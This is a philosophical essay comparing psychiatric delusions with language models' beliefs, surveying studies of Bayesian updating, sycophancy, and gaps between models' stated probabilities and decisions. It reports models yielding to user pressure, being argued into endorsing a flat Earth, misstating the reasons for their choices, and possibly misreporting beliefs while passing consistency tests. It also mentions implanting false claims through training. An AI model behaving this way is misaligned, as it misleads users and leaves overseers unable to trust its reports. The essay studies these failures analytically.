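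Motivation can also mask the capacity to respond to evidence. Some delusions are pleasant, and giving up even an unpleasant one means admitting that something has gone badly wrong with one's mind. The remaining masks are biases in reasoning, such as jumping to conclusions, which people can overcome only with effort.

Unlike Schwitzgebel, Flores thinks there is a definite answer to whether a patient believes a delusion, although masks make it hard to find. But her account may leave some cases undecided. If a patient would change his mind only after a year of therapy and a new drug, it is unclear whether he had the capacity to respond to evidence all along.

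### What patients do with counter-evidence

Flores first cites how patients argue. J.K., a woman with Cotard delusion, agreed that she could feel her heart beating and could tell hot from cold. But she said that she was dead and still had these feelings, so they could not be evidence that she was alive. When the clinicians asked whether they themselves would feel such things if they were dead, she said they would not, and that her experience was unique. Her reasoning was bad, but she saw that the evidence counted against her belief and made an exception to accommodate it.

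A man who claimed to have two families called his own story unbelievable and said he would find it extremely hard to believe if someone else told it. Flores infers that he knew which conclusion the evidence supported, and that people probably use the same capacity to judge how to respond to evidence as they do to respond to it. She finds another sign of this capacity in patients who avoid evidence. Wang wrote that during her episode of Cotard delusion she came to avoid proof that she was alive, which she would have had little reason to do if the proof could not have affected her.

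Some experiments seem to count against Flores. Todd Woodward and his colleagues found that people with schizophrenia or milder traits of the same kind adjust strongly held beliefs less than others do in response to contrary evidence. This bias against disconfirming evidence extends to topics unrelated to delusions. But they still adjust somewhat, and they respond normally to evidence in favour of their views. Other studies show that they rate a wide range of unlikely explanations as plausible, so Flores suggests that they find more ways to explain contrary evidence away.

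Patients also sometimes give up their delusions. Clinicians asked LU, a patient who thought she had died, how she had known that her grandmother was dead. She said that her grandmother had been still, with her eyes closed. LU then acknowledged that she herself was moving and talking, and became less certain. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. She may have been recovering anyway, but her doubt during the conversation looks like a direct response to what she had just acknowledged.

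Cognitive behavioural therapy provides more systematic evidence. The therapist helps the patient collect and assess evidence about the delusion. Reviews have found that this reduces how strongly patients hold their delusions, and Flores argues that these patients must already have had the capacity to respond to evidence, since a few sessions are unlikely to create it. However, most of the effects are small to medium, the latest review she cites is from 2018, and the therapy does not work at all for many patients. A patient might also improve because he trusts the therapist or feels less anxious. Flores can reply that we would expect trust and calm to unmask the capacity, but to confirm this, researchers would need to compare the therapy with equally friendly sessions that never discuss the evidence.

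Like excusing conditions, masks need independent evidence. Flores can point to some, such as the weak skin responses of people with Capgras delusion. One treatment aimed at masks trains patients to notice their own reasoning biases without challenging the delusion directly, and it too reduces delusions. This evidence supports her case for many delusions, but she can extend it to all of them only by induction.

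### Evidence in training and in context

A language model can receive evidence from its training data, which changes its weights, or from its context, which does not. A model that fails to learn from one source may still learn from the other.

Pretraining adjusts a model in many small steps over a huge amount of text, and it can make a falsehood as firm as a truth. This is why researchers can implant a false claim by training a model on documents that presuppose it. The process looks more like building up a mere association, which Flores excludes, than like weighing evidence, although training can also produce something more organised, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board. In context, by contrast, a model can update on a single sentence. If a user says that a meeting has moved to Thursday, a capable model plans for Thursday at once.

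On this test, an instance is a better candidate for having beliefs than the weights are. Flores requires the believer to be able to update the very belief that the evidence concerns, and the weights don't change during a conversation, even though they give every instance its capacity to respond.

### How far should a credence move?

A model that changes its answer has not necessarily responded to evidence. What matters is whether it moves by about the right amount. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9, meaning that it is 90% confident, that a museum opens on Mondays. A user then pastes in a guidebook page that lists Monday as a closing day. Guidebooks go out of date, but suppose that such a page is nine times as likely to turn up if the museum is closed on Mondays as it is if the museum is open. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives

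new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Multiplying the old odds of 9 to 1 by the fraction, 1/9, gives new odds of 1 to 1. The model's credence should therefore fall to 0.5.

Now suppose the user only writes "No, it doesn't." Users write this both when the model is right and when it is wrong. If the denial is 10% likelier when the model is wrong, the odds that the model is right fall from 9 to about 8.2, and its credence from 0.9 to 0.89. Even if the model mistakenly treated ten repetitions as ten separate pieces of evidence, its credence would still be 0.78. A denial from someone who works at the museum is stronger evidence, because staff rarely get the opening days wrong. So changing one's mind when a user disagrees isn't always a failure.

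A model can fail by dropping to 0.3 after the bare denial, or by staying at 0.9 after reading the guidebook. It might do both. Similarly, *The paradox of delusions* (2024) reviews some work that treats delusions as beliefs too entrenched for evidence to affect, and other work that treats them as beliefs formed on far too little evidence.

Several groups have compared models with Bayes' theorem. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method of asking a model for its credence before and after it sees some evidence, and calculating what the second credence should have been, given the first. This measures only coherence, so a model that starts from an absurd credence can still do well. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also study whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another, and conclude that the models are not consistently Bayesian. They have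 in mind fields such as medicine and law, where the evidence often leaves more than one answer open.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without reasoning updated inaccurately in both settings tested and could not reliably do even simple versions of the calculation. They then chose worse experiments to run. But getting the figure wrong is weak evidence that a model cannot respond to evidence, because many people who would sensibly start to doubt the museum's hours could not do the calculation either. The result also may not hold for models that reason before they answer, as many current ones do.

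All these tests rely on the model to report its credence. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models' reports predict their other answers and decisions well. But in two models they examined more closely, about half of the variation in credence about the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. An experimenter who asks once before presenting the evidence and once after could easily mistake this variation for a response to the evidence.

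### Yielding to pressure

Sycophancy is models' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Researchers usually attribute it partly to approval training, or finetuning on human ratings, because raters tend to like agreement. A common measure is the flip rate, the proportion of answers a model changes when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which just asking "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

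A flip rate doesn't measure how far the model's credence moved, so flipping is not as clear a failure as it looks, even though the question contains almost no evidence. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip and may be quite reasonable. A drop from 0.99 to 0.6 after a bare denial is much larger but doesn't count as a flip.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) helps with this problem by replaying the same answers from eleven frontier models with and without a line of pushback. The effect was several times larger on questions where a model had been close to giving a different answer anyway, and some of those flips may have been reasonable. But in the models that pushback affected most, about half of the total effect came from questions they otherwise answered with certainty. Those changes are hard to defend as responses to evidence. The ordinary flip rate also doesn't distinguish correcting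 a mistake from abandoning a correct answer.

The form of the pressure also matters, since the models that yielded most to an opposing opinion were mostly not the ones that yielded most to a bare challenge. Small models differ greatly too. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without any content changed 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's. If approval training does mask a capacity in these systems, the way it does so probably varies between them.

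*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text. On average, the models flipped their answers 58% of the time when the user simply stated a wrong answer, 45% when the user appealed to an authority, and 40% when the user appealed to what other people thought. We would normally expect the opposite order, since an expert's opinion or a consensus is usually better evidence than one user's assertion. The models seem to have reacted to the disagreement without giving much weight to who disagreed.

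### Arguing models out of the round Earth

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put models under pressure for much longer. They define a core belief as one that people keep even when they cannot answer an argument against it, because so much else depends on it. They chose five candidates: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4.

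The model first rejected the corresponding falsehood. The researchers then challenged it up to 20 times, without giving any evidence about the Earth, the Moon or the other topics. In some challenges, they claimed that the model only repeated its training data and so knew nothing. In others, they appealed to friendship and asked it to trust the user over the anonymous texts it was trained on. In the rest, they exploited earlier concessions or criticised the way the model argued. They ran each dialogue five times and counted a model as giving in if, in any run, it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

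Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in the autumn of 2025, and all of them gave in, typically after three to eight turns. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data, it replied that the Earth was flat. The newer models tested in February 2026 were harder to persuade. An early supplement reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had resisted on all five topics, but the revised paper of October 2026 reports that every model eventually gave in. These reports are compatible because the researchers added challenges when the newer models resisted. They first argued that a system unable to check its own reasoning could not justify rejecting any claim. If that failed, they described the model's argumentative habits back to it.

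The standard for giving in covers very different responses. A student who leaves a seminar on Descartes saying she can't be certain of anything might meet it, even though she has not come to think that the Earth is flat. Because a single run out of five was enough to count, it is also unclear how often each model yielded. The researchers did not put people through the same dialogues.

Even so, no model replied, as a person could, "I can't answer your argument, but I'm still sure that 2 + 2 = 4." According to Sokol and colleagues, the models kept their position while they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they ran out. Some later returned to it. Gemini 3 Pro said that evolution was false, but when the user demanded that it repeat this without caveats, it refused and said that its earlier answers had contradicted the scientific consensus. This makes it less likely that the model had lost its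 original view of evolution.

The experiment tests only half of what a good response to evidence involves. A model that yields to these dialogues is like one that drops to 0.3 after the bare denial. Resisting them doesn't show that a model would respond to the guidebook, because a system that never changed its answer would also pass.

Sokol and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and argued with it at length about the Moon landings. The model withdrew its claim that the landings had happened and said that, if it had to give a number, it would say 50%. The early supplement presented this as evidence that the model's usual firmness was an imposed constraint and did not reflect a core belief. Flores's distinction allows the opposite reading, that the model still had its view and the friendly persona masked it. The result fits both readings because it shows only that the firmness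 depended on the persona.

### High-confidence errors

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied persistent errors in models. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers. They measured confidence in several ways, including the probability the model assigned to its words, how often it gave the same answer again, and the confidence it stated. For one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, between 21% and 78% of its wrong answers to trivia questions counted as delusions, depending on the measure.

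When the researchers asked the models to reflect, they stood by these answers more often than by other mistakes. Further training to say "I don't know" also removed fewer of these answers than of other mistakes. Xu and colleagues think this persistence resembles that of psychiatric delusions. But a request to reflect is no more evidence than "are you sure?" is, so it should not change a confident system's answer much.

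When the researchers supplied 20 relevant passages with each question, delusions fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of all answers for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 14.6% to 4.1% for Mistral 7B. Most of these errors are therefore unlike clinical delusions, which persist despite contrary evidence. The remaining errors are more like clinical delusions, if the passages did contain the right answers.

The models also had an easier task than a patient does. They saw the passages before they answered, so they never had to withdraw an earlier answer. A better test would have the model answer first and then show it the passages. The models were mostly small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

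Xu and colleagues also traced some of the errors to training. They trained models on questions about invented entities, so that earlier knowledge could not interfere. Adding wrong answers to the data produced confident errors more often when those answers agreed with one another than when they were scattered. A sensible person treats witnesses in roughly the same way, giving their agreement a lot of weight if they are independent. But confident errors also appeared without any added wrong answers. For each of these errors, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose answer matched the model's mistake. Removing the similar questions cut these errors from 0.7% to 0.1% of answers. The model had apparently carried an answer over from questions that merely looked alike, which is closer to association than to weighing evidence.

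### A mask or a missing capacity?

Approval training might mask a model's capacity to respond to evidence, or it might have replaced that capacity with a tendency to agree. The model might also never have had the capacity.

Some evidence counts against this last possibility. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models that had only been pretrained, and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem. Something like the capacity to respond to evidence therefore seems to develop before approval training. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the models' internal updates were much closer to Bayesian than their stated ones, at least in the early rounds of a long interaction. A mask would produce such a gap, since the model would be taking in the evidence without showing it. But updating got worse as the interaction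 went on, which looks more like an ordinary limitation than like sycophancy.

The comparison with patients is imperfect because approval training changes the model's weights. A patient who comes to trust a therapist is still the same patient, but undoing approval training produces a different model. A runner who needs another year of coaching to run ten kilometres in 40 minutes can't do it now, and having done it ten years ago doesn't show that they still can. To show that approval training masks an ability to respond to evidence, researchers have to get a good response from the same weights by changing only the circumstances.

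A model that yields may instead have merely accepted the user's claim as a premise. GPT-5.2 offered to do this openly in one dialogue, saying it could reason as if the Earth were flat but could not assert that it is. Other models may do the same without saying so. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out unannounced pretence. A researcher could check with a practical request, as in the astronaut example, by asking for a flight time that depends on the shape of the Earth.

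A suitable experiment would vary evidence and pressure from the user separately. The researcher would choose claims in which the model has a credence of about 0.9, then supply no, weak or strong evidence against each one. Depending on the conversation, the user would express no opinion, insist that the claim was true, or insist that it was false.

If approval training masks the model's capacity to respond to evidence, its credence should fall to about 0.5 after the guidebook page and hardly at all after a rumour when the user has no opinion. An insistent user should push its credence up or down, but the guidebook should still have more effect than the rumour. If the capacity is missing, the strength of the evidence should make little difference even with a neutral user. The most informative case is a user who insists that the museum opens on Mondays while pasting in a page that says it is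 closed. The model should become less confident that the museum opens on Mondays if it weighs the evidence, and more confident if it simply agrees with people.

Researchers could also intervene inside the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* analyses the attention heads behind this behaviour in small open models. Attention heads are units that carry information between positions in the text. If suppressing the heads most responsible for agreement made a model stop yielding to bare denials, but it still responded to the guidebook, that would be strong evidence of a mask. If it stopped responding to the guidebook too, its apparent respect for evidence may have been another form of going along with whatever the prompt contained.

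Following one model through its development would help show whether approval training is responsible at all. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, and counts a case as sycophancy only if the model had the right answer and the suggestion argued for a wrong one. If a model already yielded just as readily after pretraining, approval training could not have made it yield.

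In all these experiments, the researchers would have to say in advance which conditions count as suitable. Otherwise, they could explain any failure by inventing another mask. They would also need to use claims and kinds of pressure that are unfamiliar to the model, because developers now train some models specifically to resist pushback. A model that has learned to keep saying the Earth is round may still give in when a user disputes a museum's opening hours.

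## Does the state guide action?

A conviction that no evidence can shift may still guide what a person does. The man who fired at his supposed second head acted on his delusion and badly injured himself. Other patients state their delusions just as firmly but do almost nothing about them. Anti-doxasticists often base their argument on these patients, because guiding action seems to be what most clearly separates belief from imagining or supposing.

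### Double bookkeeping

Porcher cites the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who observed such patients early in the twentieth century. Bleuler remarked that patients who claimed to be dogs did not bark, and that those who claimed to be kings, emperors or popes mostly did "quite banal work". The psychologist Louis Sass and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher call this double bookkeeping, as though the patient kept one set of accounts for the delusion and another for daily life. Gallagher thinks that these patients live in two realities at once. The nurses are poisoners in the delusional reality but harmless in the actual one, which is why the patient eats lunch. This description doesn't explain why the patient eats in one reality and makes accusations in the other.

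Some patients also talk about their delusions in a somewhat detached way. The man who said he had two families told his interviewer that he felt he was "concocting a story" when he described them. Porcher thinks this suggests a separate argument against doxasticism, based on what believing feels like rather than what it makes people do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with Capgras delusion may worry about their missing relative and yet cooperate or even flirt with the supposed impostor. It is odd for a man to flirt with a woman he takes for a stranger while he is worrying about what has happened to his wife. Tony Stone and Andrew Young noticed the same mismatch between what people with Capgras say and what they do, and suggested that it might be typical of delusions that follow brain injury.

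Many other patients do act on their delusions. Hans Förstl and his colleagues found physical violence in 18% of cases of delusional misidentification, the group that includes Capgras, but this figure is a poor guide to how often people act on such delusions. It is inflated because doctors are more likely to publish violent cases than quiet ones. It also leaves out most ways of acting on a Capgras delusion, such as questioning the "double" or searching for the real wife, because they involve no violence. People with persecutory delusions avoid the places and situations they think are dangerous. Some people with Cotard delusion lie motionless, refuse to eat or wash, and speak in a hollow, gloomy voice.

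Miyazono and Bortolotti add that clinicians diagnose delusions partly from their effects, such as distress, preoccupation and withdrawal from other people. A delusion with no effects except an occasional strange remark might never come to a clinician's attention. Porcher concludes that inaction cannot refute doxasticism about delusions in general. It could still show that particular patients don't believe what they say.

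### The argument from causal role

Anti-doxasticists use these cases to support the functionalist argument, which Miyazono and Bortolotti call the argument from causal role. Its premises are that many delusions don't play the causal role of belief and that a mental state is a belief only if it plays that role. Miyazono and Bortolotti reject both. Against the first, they argue that many inactive patients believe the delusion but lack the motivation to act on it. A belief doesn't lead to action without a desire, and schizophrenia can damage motivation. Depression and flattened emotion make goals seem less worth pursuing. A patient may form a goal and then lose track of it, or doubt that he could achieve it. His friends and family, who think the delusion absurd, won't help him. Sometimes there is also no suitable action to take. A woman who thinks she is dead can lie still, but she can't succeed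 in behaving as a dead person would.

This explanation is convincing when a patient does little of anything. If a man neither looks for his missing wife nor opens his post, apathy probably accounts for both. It is less convincing when he ignores his wife's disappearance but energetically pursues a mistake in his pension, or in the case of Bleuler's emperors, who were working. The evidence about motivation also comes mainly from schizophrenia, whereas Stone and Young were thinking of brain injury. One mechanism that Miyazono and Bortolotti mention, a conviction that comes and goes, is not really a lack of motivation. If a patient stops being convinced whenever he has to act, Schwitzgebel's "in-between" seems a better description of him. Miyazono and Bortolotti accept that doxasticists still have to show that their explanation is more plausible than its rivals, not just possible.

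They say that nobody has given a good argument for the second premise. One argument is that we could never identify a belief that lacked the usual effects. They reply that a broken thermometer makes it hard to find out how warm a room is, but the room still has a temperature. Another argument is that creatures with very different brains can share a belief, so the causal role must be what they have in common. But the creatures could instead share a biological function, as a healthy kidney and a failed one do.

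The comparison with the thermometer works because physicists can say what temperature is without mentioning thermometers. The malfunction theory is an attempt to do the same for belief in people. The motivational reply is easier to apply to language models, because nobody has yet found a mechanism in them whose function is clearly to produce beliefs. That reply requires an account of a model's actions, as distinct from its statements.

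### Action when every output is text

A language model only produces text, but other programs carry out some of that text. A tool call is a passage in a fixed format that another program treats as an instruction, such as to send an email or delete a file. Suppose a model managing someone's computer writes that last night's backup failed, then issues a command that deletes the original files. The mismatch between its assertion and its action resembles that of the patient who eats the food she calls poisoned.

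Code can also reveal what a model relies on. A programmer who thinks a function returns dates in the American order will write the next line to match, without stating the assumption. A model's code can depend on a claim in the same way, and it will fail if the claim is false.

Most experiments use something between assertion and action. They ask a model to make a decision, such as whether to screen a patient, but nobody acts on it. The model's choice is like a person's answer to a questionnaire about what they would do in a flood. Such answers are weaker evidence than tool calls, since they have no consequences. They still test more than a repeated assertion would, because a sensible choice depends on costs and benefits as well as on what is likely to be true.

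### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder have made the most thorough study of such choices. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of their three settings. In the medical setting, each case was a short profile of a patient, with details such as age, weight and smoking. Three of the 16 prompts asked for a judgment of how likely the patient was to have kidney disease: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision:

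- One simply asked whether to recommend screening.
- Four said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four offered a bet that would win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise.
- Four said that missing a sick patient would cost 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as screening a healthy one.

The last three groups of prompts describe the same decisions in different words, as bets, thresholds or costs. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking, on average, if the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), which is 33.3% when *r* is 2 and 5% when *r* is 19.

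Smolin and Wilder wrote *z* for the single degree of belief behind all 16 answers about a case, and assumed that the probability a model reports varies around it:

reported probability ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*).

This is a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. Its average here is *z*, and the reports cluster more tightly around *z* when *φ* is larger. For each decision *j*, they assumed that

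logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* · logit(*z*), with *βⱼ* > 0.

Here *aⱼ* = 1 means that the model takes the action, and the logit of a probability *p* is its log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The log odds that the model acts rise linearly with the log odds of its belief. *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* are fixed for each prompt and do not vary between cases. The model's decision threshold, where it is equally likely to act or not, is at logit(*z*) = −*αⱼ*/*βⱼ*.

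If *α* is 1.4 and *β* is 2, the threshold is about 0.33. A model with a degree of belief of 0.2 would then recommend screening about 20% of the time, and one with 0.5 about 80%. If *α* were 7 and *β* were 10, the threshold would be the same, but a model would almost never recommend screening at 0.2 and would almost always recommend it at 0.5.

Smolin and Wilder required that a higher degree of belief always make the action more likely, and that *z* account for everything the 16 answers had in common. Without these restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour, because it could relate to the answers in any way. Wilder points out in his account of the project that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

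They estimated the parameters from most of the cases and set aside 20% for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions mostly put the answers in the right order and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in them. Using two numbers for *z* instead of one did not improve the predictions, nor did replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve.

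A harder test was to predict decisions of an unfamiliar kind. For this, Smolin and Wilder used a single rule for all the matched prompts:

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τⱼ*)],

where *τⱼ* is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 33.3% for the bet that wins 2 points. What matters is how far the model's belief is above or below the threshold. They fitted the rule to two of the settings and two of the wordings, then applied it to the remaining setting and wording, so that it might have to predict bets about werewolves from decisions about kidneys and experiments. For the strongest models, it still put the answers in almost the right order and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation.

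Weaker models were much harder to predict. Their likelihood of acting increased with *z*, but only slightly and erratically, whereas strong models nearly always acted once *z* passed a threshold. Weak models' thresholds also depended on the wording, and were often higher for accepting a bet than for the equivalent decision described in other words. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model examined.

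Perhaps the most useful result for research on honesty comes from the simplest prompt, which asks the model how likely it thinks the event is. In the best models, this single reported probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Asking for that probability is therefore mostly enough to predict how such a model will decide in these settings. For weak models, the reported probability was a much worse guide.

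This evidence is limited in two ways. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, and 12 of the 13 decisions stated a threshold, a bet or a ratio of costs. A model could therefore estimate the probability in its reasoning and then apply the stated rule. That is one way for a belief to guide a decision, but it is easier than recognizing without being told that the probability matters. The judgments and decisions might also agree only because both depend on the facts of the case. For example, a model may have one habit of reporting a high probability for elderly patients and a separate habit of recommending screening for them.

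The branching experiment helps with the second worry. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each setting without giving a number. They then made copies of each line of reasoning and asked for a probability from each copy. Five lines of reasoning per case and five reports from each gave 750 reported probabilities per model in each setting, and about half the variation within a case came from the reasoning. In a further round, they generated 20 lines of reasoning per case and gave all 16 prompts after each one.

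Judgments and decisions usually predicted one another better when they followed the same line of reasoning than when they followed different lines about the same case. The facts about the patient were the same either way, so the improvement must have come from the reasoning. If an instance's reasoning led it to judge that a patient was ill, it tended to decide accordingly. Judgments and decisions that followed different lines of reasoning usually still predicted one another to some extent, which suggests that instances of one model start from similar beliefs.

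The shared reasoning could still have influenced the judgment and the decision separately, without any internal state that produced both. This doesn't matter on a shallow theory of belief, but someone who thinks beliefs are internal causes would want researchers to change the model's internal estimate directly and see whether its decision changes too.

### When words and choices come apart

Earlier work with older models was less favourable. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet. In one version, the model had to maximise its expected winnings. In another, it had to maximise the expected logarithm of its money,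 which calls for smaller bets. In this second version, a model that gives an event a 35% chance when the market's probability is 25% should stake (0.35 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) of its money, or about $13.

Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. The models could do the task in principle. When the market priced heads on a fair coin at 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and both Gemini models always placed the best possible bet, and every model except Gemma 2 always chose the right side.

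With a coin, though, the probability is already known. The prompt for the real questions told the model to form its own estimate before betting, and this might have differed from the estimate it gave earlier. If the market's probability is 45%, a model that first estimated 48% should bet that the event will happen, but if its new estimate is 43%, it should bet the other way. The switch need not mean that its beliefs had no influence on its bets. But random variation in the estimates can't be the whole explanation, because each model mostly took the same side in the two versions, more often than it would have if its estimates had only varied at random. Something about the betting prompt, perhaps the market's probability, seems to have shifted the models' answers systematically.

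Pal and colleagues also tested whether the models defended confident answers more than doubtful ones when a user objected. The GPT-4o models did this best. For this test, the researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to replying "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Across four sets of questions, the correlation between this confidence and how often the model stood firm averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could therefore defend its answers fairly closely in line with its confidence and still bet against its own estimates. On Schwitzgebel's view, we should describe this sort of mixed pattern in detail instead of forcing a yes or no answer about whether the model has the belief.

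Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a test that makes no assumption about what a model wants. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. If the stated probability is what the model really believes, it should satisfy two conditions:

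- **Sufficiency.** Once we know the stated probability, the model's decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill.
- **Action guidance.** As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should move towards the options that make most sense if the patient is ill.

Sufficiency requires that, given the stated probability *p*, the decision *a* is independent of the patient's true condition *θ* (*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*). Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability of a condition to each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 and rules it out in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 (45%) and 12 of the 60 (20%) have the condition, the model's decisions depended on information that its stated probability left out.

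All 16 combinations of model and medical condition failed the sufficiency test, which means that the models' decisions carried information about who was ill that their stated probabilities didn't. This resembles double bookkeeping on a small scale. The gaps were mostly modest, however. Predicting who was ill from both the decision and the stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A model could also fail this test just because it rounded its probabilities to the nearest 10%. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using the belief they inferred from all 16 answers, the remaining gap was below 5% for the most capable models.

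The results on action guidance were better. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Only one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, clearly violated the condition, and the other six were unclear. But as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. It would only have to choose as if it held the beliefs it reported.

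A model can also act on a consistent set of priorities and describe them wrongly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that each scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better in some respect, so there was always a trade-off. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave each attribute:

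logit(*p*) = *β*₀ + Σ *β_f* · *d_f*,

where *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d_f* is A's advantage over B on attribute *f*, and *β_f* is the weight of that attribute.

Across four families of fairly small models, the formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the attribute that was most influential according to the formula only 61.0% of the time. In some of these mismatches, two attributes mattered almost equally. When one attribute mattered much more than the others, the model named a different one only 11% of the time. Freedman and Toni tested which account was more accurate by removing an attribute from the descriptions in 314 mismatches. Removing the formula's top attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

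People also misidentify the reasons for their choices, so a model's doing so is weak evidence that nothing like belief guides its decisions. It is, however, a reason not to use a model's explanation of a choice to identify the belief behind it. Smolin and Wilder's favourable result for stated probabilities concerns what a model says about the world, and a model may describe a patient's kidneys more accurately than its own reasons.

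### Refusing a good bet

Smolin and Wilder raise the case of a model that says an event has a 60% chance of happening but turns down a bet at 2 to 1. If the bet wins 2 points when the event happens and loses 1 when it doesn't, its expected value is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

The model gives up an average of 0.8 points by refusing the bet. The bet is worth taking at any probability above a third, and the model put the probability at nearly twice that. Its stated belief doesn't seem to be guiding its action.

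Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion might make such behaviour rational. A cautious person can believe that a bet is favourable and still refuse it, because losing would hurt more than winning would help. But this explains the refusal only if the model is very cautious. If it weighs each point lost *k* times as heavily as each point gained, it should refuse only when 0.4*k* is more than 1.2, so *k* must be above 3.

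Risk aversion could explain why the model doesn't act on a belief, much as lack of motivation explains why the patient doesn't. In both cases the belief is present, but what the believer wants stops it from having its usual effect. Risk aversion is easier to test than lack of motivation. A model with *k* = 3.5 should refuse the 2 to 1 bet at 60%, accept it above about 64%, and accept a 3 to 1 bet at 60%. If a researcher varied the odds and one value of *k* fitted all the model's choices, that would be good evidence that the model was cautious and that its beliefs were guiding its choices. If it refused even a 19 to 1 bet on something it called 99% likely, it might simply have a rule against gambling, and its bets would not be evidence of what it believes. If every bet required a different value of *k*, that would suggest that "risk aversion" only described the model's choices without explaining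 them.

Caution can't explain the bets that Pal and colleagues observed, because a cautious gambler stakes less or refuses to bet, but doesn't bet on the side they think is overpriced. Caution also can't explain the failures of sufficiency. Yamin and colleagues show that an ordinary risk-averse agent would still pass that test, because caution changes how sure the agent must be before it acts but adds no information about the patient.

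Some models seem to err in the opposite direction, by doing too much instead of too little. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is often informative, but that they keep answering even when a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty and declining would be wiser. This fits Cappelen and Dever's conjecture that models have something like a compulsion to answer. A strong habit can stop beliefs from guiding action as effectively as apathy can.

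It is also unclear whether a model has anything at stake. A patient plainly wants some things and fears others, and clinicians can check whether he has lost interest in them. The points in these bets buy nothing, so the model's caution may only imitate the way cautious people write about gambling. However, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further study by Yamin and colleagues that inferred models' preferences from their stated beliefs and decisions together. The models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones the user specified. If those preferences are stable, researchers can use them to explain a refused bet without assuming that the model cares about points as people care about money.

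### Single decisions and sustained conduct

All these experiments ask the model the relevant question directly. The prompt describes a patient and asks about screening, which makes the relevance of kidney disease fairly obvious. People's beliefs also guide them when nobody has raised the subject. A man who really believed his wife was missing would look up when the phone rang, keep her post for her and put off the family holiday. The inactive Capgras patient seems strange because so much of his life goes on as if nothing had happened, and no single question in a clinic could reveal that.

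The equivalent for a model would be a long task in which it learned something early and needed it much later. For example, a coding agent might find at step 3 that a library returns prices in pence, then have to add up an invoice in pounds at step 40. If it divides by a hundred without a reminder, its earlier discovery has guided its action in a way that no experiment with single prompts can show. Researchers can run similar tests with claims implanted through training. Smolin and Wilder leave work beyond single decisions to future research.

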